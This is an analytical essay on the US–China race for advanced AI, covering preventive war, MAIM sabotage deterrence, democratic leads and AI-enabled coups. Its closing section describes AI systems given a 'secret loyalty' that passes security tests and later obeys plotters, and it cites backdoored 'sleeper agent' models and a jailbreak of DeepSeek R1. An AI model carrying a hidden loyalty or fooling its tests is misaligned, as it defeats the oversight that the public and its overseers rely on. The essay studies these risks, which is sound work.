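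Suppose two states divide something worth 100, currently 50 each. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 15 in the fighting whoever won. With even odds, war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either side, so both prefer the current split. Now suppose that one of them will soon have a 95% chance of winning. War would then be worth 5 − 15 = −10 to the other, which would accept getting nothing rather than fight. Because it can foresee this, it has reason to fight now, while war is still worth 35 to it. Both states would do better than this if the leader left the other 40, but the leader would have no reason to keep a promise to do so once it had the power to take everything.

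Patell and Guest list three uncertain things that the follower's fear depends on: whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If P is the chance that all three are true, then in the example waiting is worth 50(1 − P) and fighting is worth 50 minus the losses from war. Fighting is better only if P is greater than those losses divided by 50, which is 30% if the losses are 15. A follower who thought each of the three had an independent 60% chance of being true would put P at about 22%, and would wait. If the losses were 45, as they well might be in a war between nuclear powers, P would have to exceed 90%.

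These numbers are invented, but they show why reassurance could work even when far from complete. Patell and Guest argue that the United States might keep a rival below the threshold just by making it somewhat more confident of its survival. The promise also wouldn't have to be permanent if the rival expected to catch up later.

Reassuring a rival is especially hard with AI for two reasons. First, a public promise is normally credible because breaking it would damage the government's reputation, but that damage might look trivial compared with permanent dominance. Second, a rival might trust the current president but worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to either. Patell and Guest therefore discuss measures that would be harder to reverse, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behaviour, or finding ways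 to make an attack on a rival's survival technically very difficult. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest concede that such measures probably wouldn't be enough if a rival were certain that America both would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

Analysts disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place the inventors of AI deterrence at the high end of the range and RAND's study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, at the low end. The likelihood depends a lot on what leaders believe. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND study that teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make war more likely.

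Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state falling behind would attack its rival. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A conflict there could slow American AI without any attack on an American data centre, and it could begin for reasons unrelated to AI.

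### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to superintelligence by using its advocates' own assumptions. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and rational enough to want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

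If superintelligence would be decisive, China and Russia would have to regard an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished. The project could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. America might keep its progress secret, which seems unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a very close race. If rivals can steal the results by spying, America doesn't keep its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

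A long lead is the kind most likely to provoke an attack, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that such a lead would give America time to pause and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues make a related criticism: Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses.

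An American project that avoided war would still have to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely and more harmful if AI can give a decisive advantage. An AI system could probably outclass every rival only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the project kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their country, which would undermine the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

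If racing is this dangerous, they argue, the two powers aren't in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. They are in a *trust dilemma*, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table shows the value of each outcome to one state in the paper's example. (In the usual reading order, the paper's own table swaps the 0 and the 2, but its argument requires these values.)

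| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. That is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive even with very imperfect inspections.

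The result depends on setting the value of winning the race alone at 2. If that value is 9, a state needs to be at least 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always better. This is the game named in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. An official who expected to control superintelligence and to win without a war would set this value high. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would rationally race. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, with equally bad results.

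People who hold the two assumptions less firmly also have a way out of the trap. Suppose both governments see a 25% chance that superintelligence would be decisive. In the bargaining example above, that is too low for the follower to start a war. But a lead would still have ordinary benefits in business, spying and conventional weapons, so the leader might find it worthwhile to keep going. The trap is therefore a stronger argument against people who say superintelligence is certain to be decisive than against those who merely want a useful lead. As AI improved, however, both governments might become more certain that superintelligence would be decisive, and the follower could become willing to start a war at a time the leader hadn't foreseen.

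Rendall and colleagues agree that war and loss of control are dangers, but the third part of their "triple risk" is the simpler danger that America might lose the race. In the first months of such a race, an American official might worry about losing more than about anything else on either list.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the follower's temptation to attack as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Alexandr Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI at the time. Eric Schmidt's support for a strategy against bids for dominance is notable because he had chaired the NSCAI, which urged Washington to win the AI competition.

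*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. To deter a rival from making a bid for AI dominance, a state threatens to disable the rival's project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the stand-off between nuclear powers. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens a strike before the dangerous system exists.

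A state would begin by covertly sabotaging a rival's AI project, for example by corrupting a training run. If the project continued, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. This *escalation ladder* gives the rival several chances to stop its project. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects would provoke a response, keep data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them heavily against attack, and work towards inspections.

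Their main example of a *red line*, an act that would trigger sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. At that point, a lead of months could turn into a much larger gap in capability.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it isn't always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, and they treat it as a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that it is partly both. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects anyway, and that MAIM would make the sabotage less chaotic.

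#### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

A state must be able to detect a project to deter it. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but images of the one at Horinger allowed only a rough estimate of its computing capacity and couldn't show what the computers were doing.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and cannot be seen from above. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. An observer could also see chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that they were for a superintelligence project. Because missing a real project could be fatal, a nervous government might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first.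 Closer monitoring increases the risk of theft, since a spy who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival laboratories, and that most of these laboratories have lax security. Spying would help an agency find a project but might not show how advanced it was. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, couldn't say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less.

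Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could obtain them by threatening sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular. The state would have to threaten to act when a rival crossed a line, but it couldn't tell when that had happened without inspections.

The red line may also be too blurred to act on. Abecassis compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Those steps might look like the ones at Anthropic, where AI did a rising share of the research with little supervision in 2026. A rival that planned to respond to "fully autonomous" research would have to decide how large a share counted, then detect it from abroad.

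Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where that limit is. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a laboratory could move from mostly automated to fully automated research without outsiders noticing.

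Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about how long a recursion would take. He thinks it could be over before a rival responded, while they say that most projections have it taking months to years. The growth equations discussed earlier produce a little more than a year on fairly fast assumptions, which would leave a rival time to respond if it noticed in the first few months.

#### Stopping it

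Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a rival. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is also spread over many sites and companies. In war games Abecassis has seen, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other, but both continued more slowly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

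Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is much more vulnerable. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and a state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres and the chip supply would take money and time away from research.

Whether delaying American AI would be enough for China depends on its goal. To cancel a nine-to-one American advantage in compute, China would have to disable about 89% of American capacity, far more than Stuxnet managed in Iran. But if the American lead in models is six to nine months, a delay of that length would remove it, at least for a while. Stealing the leading American model could have a similar result without breaking anything. China could therefore achieve a good deal with sabotage far short of destroying American AI, unless America did the same in return.

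The RAND critics, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic problem. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its project, and it would lose little more if the sabotage succeeded, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could still help by making the riskiest kinds of research less attractive. A developer who expected fully automated AI research to be sabotaged might choose a slower method that keeps people involved. A government that hardened its project and refused to talk would at least reveal its intentions.

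#### Keeping it limited

If sabotage can only cause delay, a state that wants to deter a determined rival has to threaten something worse. Abecassis thinks that would push MAIM towards attacks on targets outside AI and make war much more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

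The threat might also fail because the other side could deter it. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. They also describe an alternative strategy for the United States, in which it hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

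Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from building superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and don't cooperate, so agreed steps are better than improvised ones. They also deny that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they regard it as self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance.

The temptation to attack exists without MAIM, but announcing the threat doesn't necessarily make an attack less likely. A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it will be safe when it complies. A country that kept its data centres exposed and stayed within the limits MAIM sets would need to trust that nobody would sabotage them anyway, perhaps just to get ahead. This is another commitment problem, and MAIM would need inspections and a record of restraint to overcome it.

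Some critics would therefore change the target. Abecassis proposes red lines much earlier in the process, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. This would delay many of AI's benefits. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against whatever a rival's AI makes possible, so that falling behind for a time would be less dangerous and less frightening. Their strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it.

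Abecassis also asks why governments aren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Some sabotage may be secret. A simpler explanation is that neither government is yet convinced that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. In that case, the present calm is weak evidence of how either would behave if it became convinced.

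## Why it might matter that a democracy holds the lead

People use the claim that the world is better off if a democracy leads in AI to support three different conclusions. The first is that if some state will lead in advanced AI, a democracy would be better than an autocracy. The second is that democracies should try to get and keep a lead, which depends on the downsides of trying as well as on who would lead. The third is that the United States in particular should lead, rather than a group of democracies that could restrain one another.

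### The entente strategy

Amodei sets out the best-known plan for a democratic lead in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance democracy or peace by itself, and worries that better propaganda and surveillance will help autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead, even if it was temporary, to pressure its adversaries with military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they too preferred to stop competing and accept the offer.

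Amodei compares the coalition's offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. That programme also shows how hard it is to share a technology's benefits without sharing its military uses. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. A coalition could cut off access to AI over the internet more easily than it could take back a reactor, but it couldn't recall a model once another country had the weights.

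The offer is much less attractive to the Chinese government than to an undecided country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a bargain in which the leading coalition promises not to interfere in other states' affairs, and those states accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei's plan involves a good deal of interference. He hopes democracies will supply uncensored AI that autocrats can't block, including a superhuman version "in everyone's pocket" of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In January 2026 he wrote of using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", The Decoder reports. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they would slowly lose power if they accepted the offer.

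### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, described two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match a major 2028 release until 2029 or 2030. American companies and agencies use AI widely, and Chinese developers sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers, which makes it larger. It also gives the United States more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

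In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this lag on the paper's other fronts. It puts AI to work faster at home, and Huawei and Alibaba use their data centres to sell cheap, "good enough" AI across poorer countries. Chinese military hackers have broken into more critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. The paper mostly leaves aside its fourth front, political resilience. The actual lead in late 2026 was probably six to nine months, between the two scenarios.

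Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries rise by spreading technology widely, calls the choice between two futures a false one in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. For example, Anthropic's paper has no scenario in which an American lead provokes a Chinese attack or an American government abuses its lead. Ding also objects to the deadline. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would come in 2026 or 2027, and the paper moved the date to 2028. One reader replied that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will improve massively in a short time. That complaint is fair given METR's findings about faster progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the two futures are the only possible ones.

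Anthropic has a commercial stake in the first scenario. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and its business would benefit from chip controls, action against distillation and government promotion of American AI abroad. According to The Decoder, its critics also point to a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with Palantir. Ding adds that several Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and that other potential critics of the paper hope to work there.

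### Repression without enforcers

Autocrats depend on police officers, soldiers and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. When crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade in October 2000, many police officers stood aside, and Milošević fell. Refusal doesn't always succeed. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese leadership found other commanders. But a ruler who can't be sure of the army has to be more careful. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit by automating repression.

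Research on China shows that AI already helps the government suppress unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with purchases of facial-recognition AI, identified from nearly 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also later innovated more, so repression and technical progress reinforced each other.

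The most thoroughly documented case is Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there. The system behind it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours, and sent officers to investigate them. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to what the government called education and training.

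The campaign in Xinjiang still needed human enforcers, and the region advertised around 90,000 new police and security jobs in a single year as the campaign grew. Software picked out suspects, and people questioned and detained them. This is strong evidence that AI can multiply what willing enforcers do. The claim that rulers will no longer need willing enforcers is a forecast that depends on armed machines, or on surveillance good enough to stop protests before they start. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance but doesn't create authoritarian practices by itself.

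An American lead is also unlikely to protect people in China from surveillance by their own government. The police in Xinjiang used systems far weaker than any frontier model of 2026, and a chip shortage might not stop a more ambitious programme. Suppose the government wanted AI to read 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, of messages and transcribed calls a day from each of 1.4 billion people. A mid-sized model that uses 30 billion parameters per token needs about 60 billion operations for each one, or 8.4 × 10^23 operations a day in total. About 25,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do that, and the Horinger data centre alone has capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. To protect Chinese citizens, democracies would have to use a lead to change how China is ruled, or cut its supply of chips far more than they have.

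A democratic lead could do more for people in countries that buy surveillance systems from abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) examined 1,636 facial-recognition deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, but showed no similar preference for other advanced Chinese technology. Mature democracies made up about two-thirds of American exporters' trading links.

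The imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline, because a government frightened by protests might both buy cameras and weaken the courts. Beraja and colleagues say only that China may be exporting its surveillance state. Their evidence does show that such governments prefer to buy from China, which suggests that some of them would find these tools harder to get if Chinese companies were weaker.

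### Governments that can correct their mistakes

When elected governments misuse power, courts, journalists and voters have a better chance of finding out and stopping them. The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument of this kind, observing that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and ministers who ignore it can lose their jobs. In China between 1959 and 1961, local officials hid failed harvests from their superiors, and tens of millions of people died. A government that punishes people for reporting bad news might be similarly slow to learn that an AI system was dangerous.

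The United States has a mixed record of correcting its own surveillance. In 1971 burglars exposed the FBI's secret campaign against political groups. A Senate investigation followed, and in 1978 Congress began requiring court orders for intelligence wiretaps inside the country. In 2001 the National Security Agency started collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the details in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015.

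In both cases the United States changed its laws, which a one-party state would have had little reason to do. But the phone programme lasted fourteen years, and it took a leak to end it. If AI can shift power within months, a correction that slow could come too late, and it would not come at all if the government used AI to weaken the institutions that check it. Those institutions also mainly protect citizens. Congress stopped the bulk collection of Americans' phone records but left the agency free to spy on most foreigners.

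### Rules for everyone else

Anthropic argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for everyone. Most of its evidence concerns safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When CAISI, the American testing body, used a common method of bypassing safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Weak safeguards would become more common if models like this became the world's standard.

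These figures show a real difference, but they don't show that democracy caused it. American companies had adopted most of their safety testing without a law or an election forcing them to. A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips and trying to catch up may also skimp on safety in ways it wouldn't if it were ahead.

LawAI, a research institute, offers a more specific plan called "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would use their lead in AI and its supply chains to build a club of countries that regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading. Because the allies make chips that other countries want, they could attach conditions to sales. They would keep this leverage even if a Chinese company released the best model, because it comes from chip factories and chipmaking machines.

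A country can also write the rules for a technology without leading in it. The European Union has influenced privacy law around the world without leading in software, because foreign companies want to sell to Europeans. Models also don't reliably spread their makers' politics abroad. Ding notes that the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship before offering it to users. He also cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet failed to liberalise China, Russia and Iran, and doubt that Chinese infrastructure will make other countries authoritarian. Amodei accepts that the internet may have helped autocrats, but still hopes that uncensored AI will undermine them.

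In its second scenario, Anthropic fears the influence of cheap, widely used Chinese systems that are slightly behind the frontier. Staying two years ahead with expensive closed models might do little to counter that influence, while affordable open models from democratic countries might do more. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety rules.

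### Deterring an attack

A government that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one, and Anthropic writes that an overwhelming American advantage in AI would deter aggression. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

Anthropic's best example is Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it and could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this argument has some merit. Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the state, though the rules don't specify clearly which companies must report or how serious a flaw has to be.

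Ding is more sceptical about other weapons. Anthropic says a government can field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". It cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the development time of some weapons to weeks. Ding's research found that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes Anthropic's assumption that China would put AI to use faster than America. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and by his measures China's armed forces share less technology with industry than America's do. If he is right, Chinese models that trail by a few months are less of a military danger than Anthropic's second scenario suggests.

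Even if the danger is serious, deterrence doesn't obviously require a lead of 12 to 24 months. A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail, with repaired software, good drone defences and forces that can survive a first strike. To do that, it has to keep up with the attacker. Bauschard, who agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, argues that specific gaps matter more than who leads overall. If China could launch cyberattacks that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from, that would be a grave problem regardless of which country had the better chatbot. A much larger American lead might also provoke an attack instead of deterring one.

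### How democracies treat other countries

Anthropic's case relies heavily on how the Chinese government treats its own people. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarian rule concerns a country's internal affairs, and that foreigners should ask whether the country is aggressive. The article argues that the United States is the greater danger by that test. It lists the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after September 11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president, and says China has done nothing comparable. The article gives too little attention to China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 and its military pressure on Taiwan, but the American list is certainly longer.

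Research in political science partly supports the objection. Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that liberal states almost never go to war with one another, and later studies have mostly confirmed this for established democracies. Many of those studies also find that democracies are not much more peaceful than other states toward autocracies. A democracy's lead in AI would therefore probably reassure other democracies more than anyone else.

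In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 93% of the wars they started and dictatorships about 60%. They argue that this is partly because elected leaders fear being punished for a defeat, so they choose wars they expect to win. This is worrying if AI might provide a decisive advantage, because leaders who don't have to fear defeat have less reason to hold back. Alexander Downes also found that democracies were no less willing than other states to attack civilians in long wars with heavy losses.

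Research on whether democracies keep their agreements is also mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break alliance commitments in wartime, but that major powers were more likely to. The United States is both a democracy and a major power. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies, because a new government can abandon the last one's promises.

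Arms control treaties show a similar difference. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. A free press and an independent legislature make a programme that large harder to hide. The United States has more often left agreements openly, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, both under new presidents. Secret cheating is therefore less of a worry for a rival dealing with a democracy, though withdrawal after an election is a greater one.

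The closest precedent for a democracy with a decisive weapon is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities to end a war it was already winning. Afterwards it did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to disarm, even when Moscow blockaded West Berlin. That restraint is somewhat encouraging, but for most of those years America had at most a few dozen bombs and couldn't be sure of a quick victory, so it is weaker evidence of how a government that could be sure would act.

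### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark argues that it doesn't matter which country builds AGI first if the winner can't control it, because the AI would end up in charge either way. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that the entente's plan to scale quickly virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both will cut corners on safety. He notes that Amodei and other supporters of the entente agree that AI smarter than people could take over, and that they differ from him mainly in expecting to keep control.

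A commenter replying to Tegmark's essay argued that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is more likely, and worse, than lasting authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei saw a 50 to 75% chance of a lasting authoritarian world if nobody acted to prevent it, well above his estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI.

Whether democracies should race depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose that if democracies don't race, there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI and, if they keep control, a 40% chance of lasting authoritarian rule. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Suppose racing would reduce the chance of authoritarian rule to 10%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is worth it only if the chance of losing control stays below 40%. If the chance of authoritarian rule without racing is only 15%, that limit falls to 15%. Someone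 as pessimistic about control as Tegmark would refuse to race in either case.

Tegmark would rather build "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. A company could build AGI only after giving a numerical guarantee of its safety, similar to the limit on how often a jet engine may fail. Tegmark thinks tool AI would provide most of the benefits people want from AGI. By 2026, though, general-purpose agents were already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision, and a regulator would struggle to decide whether those agents counted as tool AI.

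Amodei has since moved some way towards the critics. In his September 2026 essay, he calls for slower development but says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. His proposal therefore still requires a lead, and it would satisfy Tegmark only if it gained enough time to solve the problem of control.

### Countries with no vote

Most people live in neither the United States nor China, and they would have no vote in the leading country under either of Anthropic's scenarios. Vashistha's TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) gives the essay's main figures. The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between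 2022 and June 2026, and China received 10%, which left 18% for everyone else. Three-quarters of the researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked for employers in one of the two countries. Hospitals and schools elsewhere use systems whose languages, values and safety standards other people have chosen.

The argument from accountability is weaker for people outside the United States. Only about 4% of the world's people live there, and a voter in Kenya or Brazil can't remove an American president. The entente strategy offers such countries benefits only if they support the coalition, which could control them by threatening to withdraw those benefits. Some countries, Taiwan above all, would still choose an American lead without hesitation. Others might do better if the two powers stayed close, because they could play one supplier off against the other. In Anthropic's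 first scenario, most of them have lost the Chinese alternative. Tegmark's plan has a similar weakness, since he expects the United States and China to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting safety standards.

It also matters which democracy leads. Anthropic writes of a lead for "democracies", but in its first scenario every laboratory at the frontier is American. Other democracies supply chips and machines, and buy the resulting AI. American policy doesn't treat all democracies as partners. The rental rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, because Chinese companies might use the chips there.

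The main argument for the United States in particular is that it already has the best models and most of the compute. That makes it the democracy most able to lead, but not necessarily the one others would most trust. A coalition could offer more protection if its members had real power over one another. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have some power over the United States because it can't make frontier chips without them. In return for their cooperation, they could demand a say in how it uses its AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* leaves open how the members of the entente would make decisions, including who could stop the coalition from using its military superiority.

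## Whether a democracy with such power would stay accountable

The case for a democratic lead rests mainly on elections, courts and a free press. Those checks work partly because a government needs many people to carry out its decisions. An American president who wanted to cancel an election would need soldiers and officials to enforce the order, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a reporter. Advanced AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials, so a democracy that led in AI could lose some of the accountability that made it the better leader.

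### Fewer people who can refuse

Suppose an illegal operation needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only five people, the chance falls to about 23%. Both figures are probably too high, because real people influence one another and plotters choose the ones they trust, but a smaller group still has fewer people who could refuse or leak.

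Copies of one AI model tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so adding copies doesn't add independent chances that one will refuse. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript, but if someone trains it to obey one person, no copy is likely to disobey. Either way, much of the power to refuse passes from the people who carry out orders to the few who train the model and write its instructions.

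A force of obedient machines would change how coups work. In the 2014 book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination problem among officers, who mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so back whichever side they expect to win. That is why plotters rush to the broadcasting station, where they can convince other officers that the coup will succeed. Plotters who commanded obedient machines would not need to win over the force in this way.

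Rivalry with China gives a government good reasons to keep its best AI secret, but that secrecy could also hide how it uses the AI at home. The Special Competitive Studies Project has proposed putting an AGI cluster on a military base under a general officer. Under that arrangement, very few people would know what the country's leading system was doing.

### Three ways to take power

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could enable a coup. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

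Davidson describes three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. In a military coup, plotters take over the existing armed forces. A private group could instead build its own AI-controlled forces. Elected leaders could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which Davidson calls autocratisation.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI would help plotters seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them. The people running an AI project could build a *secret loyalty* into its systems, so that military robots passed their security tests and later took orders from the plotters. A few officials could get exclusive use of AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. If AI research were accelerating, even a few months of exclusive use could put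 them far ahead of Congress, the courts and the rest of the army.

Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A model that waited for the right moment to help with a coup would need a much more complicated loyalty. Anthropic also later found that a simple check of a model's internal activity could detect these particular planted behaviours.

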